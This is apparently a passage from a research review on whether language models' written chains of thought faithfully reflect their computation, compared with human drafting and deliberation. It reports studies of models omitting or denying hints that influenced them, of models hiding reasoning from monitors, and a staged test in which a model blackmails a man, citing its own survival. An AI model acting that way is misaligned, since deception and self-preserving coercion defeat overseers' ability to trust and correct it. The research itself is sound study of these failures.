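The 2% is also hard to believe. When the researchers showed Kimi just one sentence of its reasoning, it recovered its answer 91% of the time, and a single sentence can't usually contain the solution to a problem with several steps. When Kimi classified film reviews as positive or negative without written steps, it scored 3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tried other prompt formats, got 0%, and took this as proof that the format was not to blame. But a score of 0% on a choice between two answers suggests that the marking program often found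 no answer.

The figures for o4-mini have the same problem. When given one sentence of its reasoning about a film review, it matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, again far below chance. Some answers counted as changed may have been missing. OpenAI also keeps o4-mini's raw chain of thought private, so the deleted sentences must have come from its visible reply. The study is therefore weak evidence that o4-mini reasons more faithfully than other models.

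The need for written steps is clearer in smaller open models. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps and 8.7% when told to give only the answer.

They then copied the hidden state of a single token from a written chain into a run in which the model had to answer directly. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copy led to the right answer, and this included most of the problems where the original chain had been wrong. They infer that the hidden states contained enough information to solve the problem. But they tried every token at half of the layers, so a 100-token chain gave them 1,600 attempts. Many successful copies also made the model write out its steps again, which may have been enough to produce the right answer. Copies from the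 first quarter of a chain worked best, although the model had done little of the calculation by then.

### Dots instead of words

Even if a model needs to write something before it answers, the content may not matter. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of dots and found no gain over answering immediately. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer could learn to use dots with the right training.

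The main task in "Let's Think Dot by Dot" gives a model a list of items, each made up of a few digits. The model must decide whether the list contains three items whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 sum to 10, and so do the second digits. A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with a row of dots between the question and the answer. Without dots, it failed on the harder versions, even after five times as many training steps. The model can use the hidden state at each dot to add one pair of items, and a later layer can check for a third item that brings the sum in every position to a multiple of 10.

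In an unusual training setup, Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with written chains that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order, so the work was already divided into independent parts. The model didn't learn to use dots from more natural chains, in which later steps depended on earlier results. Dots add room for parallel work, but not for a long series of dependent steps.

Recent large models can use filler without this training. Greenblatt found that adding numbers after a question helped Gemini 3 Pro, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) later reported similar gains in two open models. On short systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In the researchers' comparisons, numbers and letters in order helped about as much as dots, and scrambled sequences helped less.

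The researchers could also see some of what the models computed at those positions. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the hidden states at the dots tended to contain the first number, then the second, and finally the sum. To test whether the answer depended on these states, the researchers copied the keys and values stored at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%. The model evidently used information stored at the dots, but when copying changed the answer, it mostly did so by disrupting the calculation.

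Text can help a model without meaning anything to a reader, but that doesn't make the words in an ordinary chain equivalent to dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working on the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its hidden states just before the model wrote it. With dots, the computation looked more like a normal forward pass spread over extra positions. The written steps, unlike the dots, seem to have divided the calculation into a sequence.

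### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics*, from Kambhampati's group, tested the role of meaning in another way. The group trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. In the normal training data, each maze came with its correct path and a trace, a step-by-step log of how the A* search algorithm had explored that maze. In the "swapped" data, each maze came with its correct path but a different maze's trace.

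A model trained without traces found a valid path in 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with correct traces and 83.3% for one trained with swapped traces. The researchers also trained a second pair of models on open, cave-like mazes, one with each kind of trace. On cave-like mazes generated by a different method, the model trained with swapped traces scored 95.4% and the one trained with correct traces scored 62.1%. After reinforcement learning, the first swapped-trace model found valid paths in 99.5% of mazes of the type it was trained on, although none of the accompanying traces was valid for its maze.

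A swapped trace contains no information about the maze, so it must help for some other reason. The researchers suggest that models benefit from any consistent pattern, because accuracy dipped when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. The experiments with dots suggest that the extra positions may also be useful on their own. Training a model on sequences of dots as long as the traces would help separate the two explanations.

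Despite this result, the normal model may still have used its own traces. It was trained on correct traces, so using their content could help it find the path, whereas a model trained on swapped traces does better by disregarding them. Researchers could test this by altering a correct trace partway through and checking whether the path changes, as Lanham and colleagues did with the figures for televisions.

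The effect of reinforcement learning is more worrying for anyone relying on written reasoning. Rewarding correct paths raised the accuracy of the normal model trained on cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training also rewarded correct answers without checking the steps, so the same could have happened there.

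### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues draw on these results to argue that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as a record of thought. Their argument has five main premises.

1. Training for reasoning usually rewards the final answer, so it does not require the text before the answer to be valid.
2. Models learned from human writing, so they can imitate phrases such as "hmm" and "aha" without using them as people do.
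3. Where researchers can check the text, correct answers often follow invalid steps, and training on irrelevant steps can work as well as training on correct ones.
4. The length of the text is a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a grid with no walls in the way.
5. In an experiment with human participants, seeing the text or a summary of it made people trust an answer more, even when the answer was wrong.

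They conclude that users should judge an answer by checking the answer itself, and that developers should not give up accuracy to make the chain of thought readable. They accept that the text helps the model and that some passages may correspond to real reasoning, but they object to relying on that correspondence.

The premise about rewards is true, but a reward for correct answers also favours any text that helps the model reach them. Correct intermediate results help when a problem has many steps that depend on earlier ones. Without them, the accuracy of He and colleagues' small transformers fell to chance.

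The premise about invalid steps is based largely on small models trained for a single formal task, which may not represent frontier models. A language model has learned from pretraining what "3 + 6" usually leads to, whereas a maze model has learned nothing about its tokens before it trains on the task. Kambhampati's group partly answered this objection by finding broadly similar results when they trained the pretrained Qwen3 8B on maze traces, and when they trained Llama and Qwen models on wrong steps for question answering. But those models were imitating traces that researchers had supplied, while a frontier model develops much of its written reasoning through its own attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy in a 120-billion-parameter model, so the content of some steps does seem to matter in larger models.

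The experiment on trust is a good reason for caution, because a persuasive explanation can mislead people even if the model used all of it to produce its answer.

### Causes that the text leaves out

Planting hints in prompts is the standard way to check whether a chain of thought reports what influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces the method in modern language models to Turpin and others (2023), who added material favouring a particular answer to prompts. It reports that the models' answers shifted but their reasoning did not mention the influence. In later work on reasoning models, some models denied seeing a hint that had affected their answer.

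According to Brauer and colleagues, Yanda Chen and others (2025) found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they often acknowledged it less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models still acknowledge such hints more often than ordinary models do.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This is a reasonable test of whether the model used the text, but it does not show whether the text included everything that influenced the model, which someone looking for bias or deception needs to know.

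Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the researchers' example its reasoning correctly put the two places in different hemispheres. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

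The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini gave such contradictory justifications on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04% (two pairs).

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may lead the model to recall different facts, in which case each chain could accurately report what the model recalled. But the lean towards one answer was systematic, and probes could partly predict it from the hidden states before the model had written anything, which counts against this explanation. The low rates of contradiction for reasoning models are encouraging, but they apply only to simple factual comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself on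 these comparisons, yet it often failed to mention hints in the other experiments.

### Working backward from the answer

Attribution graphs can distinguish some real calculations from explanations a model has built to fit an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply a number by 5 and round the result down. When the number was the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote 0.8, and the graph contained the calculation it described. They then used the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute on its own, and the user said they had got 4 as the final answer. Haiku again wrote 0.8, but this time the graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's 4, using 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 is 4. The cosine is about 0.755 if 23,423 is in radians, or 0.921 if it is in degrees.

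Both sets of written steps look like ordinary arithmetic, so a reader could not tell from the text alone which one Haiku had built backward. These selected examples from one small model show that backward reasoning can happen, but they don't show how common it is.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for rationalization on a larger scale in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question with and without a hint, and compared the two answers to find cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. They then trained probes to recognise these cases from hidden states, leaving out chains that mentioned the hint. A probe given only the hidden state from before the model started writing did about as well as GPT-5 nano given the entire chain. A probe applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano.

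This does not prove that the models had settled on their answers before they wrote anything. A probe may instead detect that a model is unsure about a question and therefore likely to follow a hint. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and a stronger model might have found more in the text. The probes could identify the hinted option at the start of the chain and again near the end, but hardly at all in the middle. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the models returned to the hint as they approached the answer. If so, part of the hint's influence may have bypassed the written argument.

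Even when a model's answer is fixed before it writes a chain of thought, the chain can still give the right reasons for that answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a chain mainly when the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

### When the task is too long to do without writing

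Many of the worst results come from questions that a model can answer with little or no writing. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, Emmons and others (2025) argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor without substantial help. Emmons and others propose judging a chain by whether it lets a monitor detect what matters, not by whether it describes the computation completely.

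The limits on a single forward pass support this argument, because a model that has to write down intermediate results must also be able to use them in later steps. The results on AQuA are consistent with this. Of the datasets Lanham and colleagues tested, it was the one where their model gained most from writing out its reasoning and depended most on what it had written. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that most models' performance on hard programming tasks collapsed when the researchers cut 10% of the reasoning. But the models solved few of these tasks before the cut (DeepSeek-R1 solved one in seven), so a collapse could mean losing only a handful of solutions.

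The argument covers the steps the model needs, but not everything that influences them. A professor's opinion could influence which calculations a model does, even if the model needs all of them and never mentions the opinion.

### Running the reasoning again

Resampling avoids some of the problems with deleting or editing steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue its chain of thought 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Because the model generates all the later text again each time, this method can detect a sentence whose effect appears only much later.

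In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first worked towards an answer of 20. But the first 6 contributes only three digits (110), so the correct answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model's plan changed to converting the number to decimal and then to binary. Runs that continued from there were much more likely to reach 19. When the researchers forced an answer immediately after that sentence, the model still got it wrong because it had not yet done the conversion, so a test based on early answers would have missed the most important sentence in the chain.

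In 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer most. Calculations had the largest effect when the researchers forced the model to answer early, but resampling showed that earlier plans had often made those calculations almost inevitable. The chains came from only ten mathematics problems, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

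A model may bring back an idea that researchers have removed from its chain of thought, so Macar and colleagues resampled the rest of the chain until the idea stayed out. They tested this on a staged scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Some chains contained statements that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these statements had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing the sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

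In the same study, sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other chains had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with a similar purpose that the model produced in context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. Models may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit what they were writing, so a small response to an edited step doesn't show that the original step was unimportant.

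### What outsiders can test now

Resampling requires access to the raw chain and the ability to continue it from any point. Outsiders can do this with open models such as DeepSeek-R1, but not with the leading products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which do not publish their raw chains. The visible reply is a poor substitute because it can omit hints that the chain acknowledges. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often open models acknowledged hints in their thinking and in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did so in 93.0% of its chains and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% of its chains and 72.5% of its answers.

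These rates come from a keyword search, which can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. When another language model judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rate was 74.8%. But the gap for GPT-OSS-120B is too large for the method alone to explain. If closed models behave similarly, an answer or summary that omits a hint is little evidence that the raw chain omitted it too. Outsiders also can't use a summary to check the raw chain, even if the summary is convincing. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, only OpenAI and people it gives access to can delete steps from the original chain, resample them or compare them with the hidden states.

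## How does this compare with human drafting and deliberation?

A person's written working, like a model's, is an incomplete record of how they reached an answer. Psychologists have tried for decades to fill in the rest, often by asking people to think aloud while they write or solve problems. Their findings allow a more exact comparison with models than similarities in wording, such as both sometimes writing "wait".

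### Planning, drafting and reviewing

In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes published the best-known model of how people write. Its three main processes are planning, turning ideas into sentences, and reviewing. Planning includes generating ideas, organising them and setting goals, and reviewing includes judging the text and revising it. A "monitor" controls when writers switch between these processes, and they can switch before finishing one. For example, a writer may stop in the middle of a sentence to change the plan. The text so far also affects what comes next.

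Flower and Hayes relied on writers thinking aloud, which captures only the thoughts that people are aware of. They learned little about how people form sentences, because writers are mostly unaware of how they do it. Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. He added working memory, whose absence he called an oversight, and removed the monitor, planning and reviewing as separate parts. He had come to see making a written plan or revising a text as special cases of writing.

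In 1987 Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia described children who wrote down what they knew in roughly the order it came to mind, and experienced writers who changed their ideas while working out how to express them. A model always generates text in order, but a reasoning model can abandon a plan halfway through and start another, as an experienced writer might.

### Memory, speed and language

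People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that working memory holds about four items. In the experiment in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, people ran short programs in their heads and were slower and made more mistakes as the programs got longer.

As *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* points out, a transformer's attention can reach every part of a text at once, so it does not forget the start of a puzzle as a listener might. But it can fit only so many dependent steps into one forward pass, so writing helps people and models for partly different reasons. A person writes down a carry to avoid forgetting it, while a transformer can build on the written carry in later passes.

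Another common comparison is with fast and slow thought. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* describes the usual division between System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on mental shortcuts, and System 2, which is deliberate and takes effort. Psychologists dispute this division. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul (2009) and David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) objected that the properties of each system do not reliably occur together. For example, a skilled driver steers quickly and with little effort, but does so on purpose. Matching System 1 with a single forward pass and System 2 with a chain of thought is also unreliable, since GPT-6 Astra can apparently follow several dependent steps without writing any of them.

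Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that human thought does not need language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand speech after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and play chess. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language respond little during many reasoning tasks. Notes and inner speech may still help people think, but on this evidence they are not the thinking itself. Andrea Gregor de Varda, who works in Fedorenko's laboratory, suggests something similar about models in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so he thinks the real computation is probably abstract and happens without language.

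### What a writer can do that a model cannot

The table compares a person working on a draft with the three ways in which a single model can go over a problem repeatedly.

| | Person drafting | Layers in one pass | Loops | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one step? | A new idea, a new phrase or a change to the text | One layer's attention and feed-forward network | One run through a shared block of layers | One forward pass, which adds a token |
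| What carries over? | The draft, any notes, long-term memory and a few items in working memory | The hidden state at every position | The hidden state at every position | The text so far and the keys and values stored for it |
| Can earlier work change? | Yes, the writer can delete or rewrite any part | Yes, later layers can alter the hidden states | Yes, until the model writes the next token | No, the model can only add a correction |
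| Who decides to stop? | The writer, an editor or a deadline | The designer, who fixes the number of layers | The designer or operator, or a stopping rule learned in training | The model, within limits set by the developer and user |
| What can an observer read? | Drafts, crossings-out and anything the writer says aloud | Nothing without access to the hidden states | Nothing without access to the hidden states | The chain, if the developer shows it |

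Human drafting is closer to looping than to a written chain in how freely writers can change earlier work, but like a chain, it leaves text that others can read.

When a model stops reasoning depends partly on a setting chosen for it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, notes that companies sell thinking as a setting, which on OpenAI's reasoning models runs from "none" to "max". Raising the setting on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 made it write about 2.5 times as much and increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. An editor who moves a deadline affects a writer in much the same way, but a writer can also put a draft aside and reread it fresh the next day.

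### One proof, revised twice

Suppose a student has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. She writes that a = 2k + 1 and b = 2k + 1, so a + b = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even. On rereading, she sees that using the same k for both numbers makes them equal, so the proof covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. She replaces the second k with m. Her next line no longer follows, and the proof stays inconsistent until she changes that line too, to a + b = 2k + 2m + 2 = 2(k + m + 1).

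A reasoning model that made the same mistake in its chain of thought could not cross it out. It might write that this assumes a = b, define b as 2m + 1 and redo the sum, but the faulty line would stay in the text, and every later pass could still draw on it. This may do no harm here, but models sometimes continue from a wrong figure in their own working, as Lanham and colleagues found when they planted one. The model would then write out the whole proof again as its answer, as the student might make a fair copy, and a reader who saw only the answer would not know there had been a mistake.

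A looped model could in principle change k to m in its hidden states before writing either letter, so even the full chain would show no correction. A model working as an agent with a text editor could also delete the faulty line from a document, as the student did. But its input at the next step would normally still include a record of the edit.

### Seconds and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared how long people took to answer problems with how many tokens models wrote before answering the same ones. An early version of the study covered four kinds of problem, and the published version covered seven. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC's grid puzzles took the most of both.

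In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report correlations between the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains and people's response times, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times. Between the averages for whole tasks, it was 0.97. That figure comes from only seven task averages, and one very easy task and one very hard one can produce a high correlation even if the tasks between them are out of order.

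Later studies partly agree that models use more reasoning tokens on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found this pattern in content moderation dilemmas. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models chose between possible explanations. People took longer on longer questions because there was more to read (a correlation of 0.67), but the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning still tracked their response times after the researchers controlled for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that slowed people down, but this result did not hold across models.

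### Does a longer chain mean harder thinking?

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning tokens affected accuracy. They made GPT-OSS-120B write more, less or nothing before answering six of the tasks used by de Varda and colleagues. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. On a set of 12 sums, the model also wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, although people took longer over the double-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write more on harder problems because their training examples are longer for those problems.

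The finding about accuracy shows that the model did not need most of its written reasoning on these tasks, but not that the length of that reasoning is unrelated to difficulty. People who are rushed through easy sums also get most of them right, yet their usual response times can still reflect how hard the sums are. Hu and Wang cite an experiment that counts against the suggestion about training examples. In it, models learned by imitating the chains of other models that had learned by reinforcement. If the link with human response times came from copying examples, imitation should have preserved it, but the average correlation fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the imitators.

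Hu and Wang's experiment is less informative. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort and found nearly the same correlation with human response times at each setting. They conclude that a model learns during training how to divide its effort between problems, and that the setting only places an upper limit on that effort. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and made almost no difference on arithmetic. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a constant correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 2.5 times as much at a higher setting, which shows that the setting can do much more than limit effort on other models and harder problems.

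Their results on arithmetic are more useful. They compared sums with and without a carry, sums of two and three numbers, one-digit and two-digit sums, and addition and subtraction. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons, including most of those between one and two digits, where Vankov and colleagues had seen no difference in their 12 sums. But many of the differences were small, and not all were statistically significant.

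Even a perfect correlation would not show that people and models use the same method. Suppose two people check a list for repeated names. One compares each name with all the others, and the other sorts the list alphabetically and looks for matching neighbours. Both take longer on longer lists, so their times will be closely correlated. Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues accept this point and defend the correlation as evidence about which problems deserve more effort, not about the steps that people or models go through.

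### Who gives up?

A correlation between problems also doesn't show what happens within one problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzes the data of de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same item. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models produced longer chains when they failed. The ratio of effort on successful attempts to effort on failed ones was about half as large for models as for people.

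The most likely reason is that some people gave up early. Among the wrong answers, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some people stopped after a brief try while others worked hard and still failed. Giving up saves a person time, but failing quickly would not have raised the reward of a model trained like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because that reward did not depend on length. The models' failed chains on these puzzles also contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful chains of the same length.

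Models do not always persist on hard problems, and those in Apple's study wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them. Wang's result was also less clear on another task, about relations between objects, where each model made only five to eight errors. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is mostly between different models on the same puzzle. Running one model many times on each puzzle would show whether its failed attempts are longer than its successful ones.

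### Episodes of problem solving

The content of a chain of thought gives a closer comparison with human deliberation than its length does. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, recorded hundreds of hours of people thinking aloud over unfamiliar problems. In 1985 he divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring. People's success depended only partly on what they knew, and much depended on how they managed that knowledge. In about 60% of his recordings of students, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it whether or not it was working.

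Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied these labels to 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. For example, "But wait, hold on" counts as monitoring, and a suggestion to try different values of x as exploring. They describe the order of the episodes as strongly aligned with human behaviour. But they did not label any human solutions for comparison, and some of the order, such as planning a step before carrying it out, would appear in almost any sensible solution.

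A larger study shows more clearly how reasoning models differ from ordinary ones. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label 410,991 sentences written by 15 models, after finding that its labels matched human ones about 86% of the time. On olympiad-level problems, DeepSeek-R1 spent 36% of its tokens on implementing, 31% on analysing, 10% on verifying and 9% on exploring. Phi-4, an ordinary model, spent 64% on implementing and almost nothing on exploring. Reasoning models also moved back and forth between exploring, monitoring and verifying, while ordinary models mostly went straight to the answer.

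Wrong solutions contained more exploring, while correct ones more often moved from exploring to monitoring or fresh analysis. This resembles the behavior of the students Schoenfeld studied, who seldom stopped to ask whether their approach was working. But hard problems probably cause both more exploring and more mistakes, so we can't conclude from this that exploring leads to errors.

Other results look less human. The reasoning version of Qwen3-32B spent 56% of its tokens on verifying when solving easy school problems, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. Few people would spend over half their time checking the easier work. The mix of episodes can also depend on the training method. One method for shortening a small model's chains cut its verifying from about 1,130 tokens per problem to 170, whereas the method in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) shortened chains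 and kept nearly the same mix. A human-looking mix may therefore reflect how developers trained a model more than how it finds answers.

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 reasoning chains from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as backtracking and breaking a problem into parts, and found that models used nearly all of them. Models and people differed mainly in how they monitored their own reasoning. When people went wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent and they commented more on what they did not know, whereas models' chains still read smoothly. Models also tended to start building a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved. Telling the strongest models to follow the order of steps found in successful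 attempts raised their accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points, so they had some abilities that they did not use unprompted. The same instructions made weaker models perform worse.

### Similar scores by different routes

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates two parts of a decision. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then must name the biased one.

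Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, its chance rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. If it shows green, its chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 3 × 0.5), about 6%, so the player learns much more from a single green result than from a single red one. The best strategy is to press the most likely available button every time and name the most likely one at the end. This strategy wins 67.8% of games.

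The 46 people who finished the experiment played 100 games each and won about 61%, roughly the same as the best models. Guiomar and colleagues then measured how much of each player's shortfall came from poor button presses by calculating how often a perfect judge would have won with the results that player had collected. The rest of the shortfall came from drawing the wrong conclusion from those results.

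| Percentage points lost through | People | Models with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of buttons | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Wrong conclusion from the results | 5.8 | 2.9 |

People collected evidence almost perfectly but made less of it than they could have, whereas models collected evidence less well but made better use of it. The total losses were similar, at about seven points for people and eight for models, so they don't show this difference. In the eight models tested at both low and high effort, more reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points but the loss from poor choices by only 3.0. Too little writing does not explain the smaller gain, since GPT-OSS-20B spent more tokens on choosing a button than on its final answer.

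The researchers also examined GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states during a game in which the evidence favored button C until about round 11 and then favored A. At high effort, the hidden states moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A, but at low effort they stayed near C. This is a correlation from one game, but it suggests that the extra reasoning helped the model switch to A. Training on human choices did not produce human strategies either. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, did little better than chance.

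### Do people pass the tests set for models?

People also use shortcuts in place of methods they already know. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Daniel Kahneman, who made the problem famous, reported that more than half of the students tested at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, although they could all do the arithmetic.

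*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that early GPT models made more mistakes of this kind as they grew, but that the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them, even when they had to answer without writing any steps. Some people also answer correctly without slow thought. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure, while they also had to remember something else, and then let them think again. Many of those who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had given it the first time, so they had no mistake to correct when they thought again.

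People also let their beliefs interfere with logic. An example is the argument that all whales live in water, some mammals live in water, and therefore some mammals are whales. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the mammals in the water might all be seals. The flaw is easier to see if "sharks" replaces "whales". In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models three kinds of logic problem with varying content. According to EurekAlert!'s *Reasoning test examples*, both were generally more accurate when the content fitted expectations about the real world.

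Researchers look for the same failure when they change the names in a mathematics problem, and on some tests people now show it more than models do. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, 19% of people solved a modified version in English, while ChatGPT solved it in 85% of attempts, Claude in 98% and Gemini in all of them. The task is famous, so the models may have learned from discussions of it. In Russian, ChatGPT solved it in only 45% of attempts, slightly below the 49% of people who did, which would be strange if it had a general grasp of the logic.

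### Reasons made up afterwards

People do not reliably know what influenced them, either. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A model does much the same when it adopts a professor's suggested answer and never mentions the professor.

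In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph so that people could explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is similar, because its features suggested that it had used a different method.

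In these experiments, people explained their choices afterwards. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that people report their current thoughts much more accurately than the causes of a past decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer and the model can use it, so a person's working on paper is a fairer comparison than a shopper's account of choosing stockings. By that standard, the chains that leave out a hint look worse than the human explanations do. Developers also read chains of thought to check whether a model is safe, a purpose the shoppers' explanations don't serve.

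### Shared faults and shared mechanisms

Most people can reason even though their beliefs sometimes lead them to make mistakes in logic, so similar mistakes do not prove that a model cannot reason. But the evidence does not support concluding from these shared mistakes that models reason as people do.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas explain how a pretrained model could show a human bias without having the human weakness behind it. They imagine a program trained to tell harmless tumours from dangerous ones. If it were asked to guess patients' sex from the same scans and did worse on older patients, this would not reveal a bias in how such programs judge sex, because nobody had trained it to judge sex. Pretraining likewise rewards only likely text, and true statements are more common in print than false ones, so the model may favour a believable conclusion whether or not it follows from the premises.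 A person who accepts the argument about whales, by contrast, has usually understood the question and failed to check the logic. Their explanation applies less well to the models people use, which have since been trained to answer correctly.

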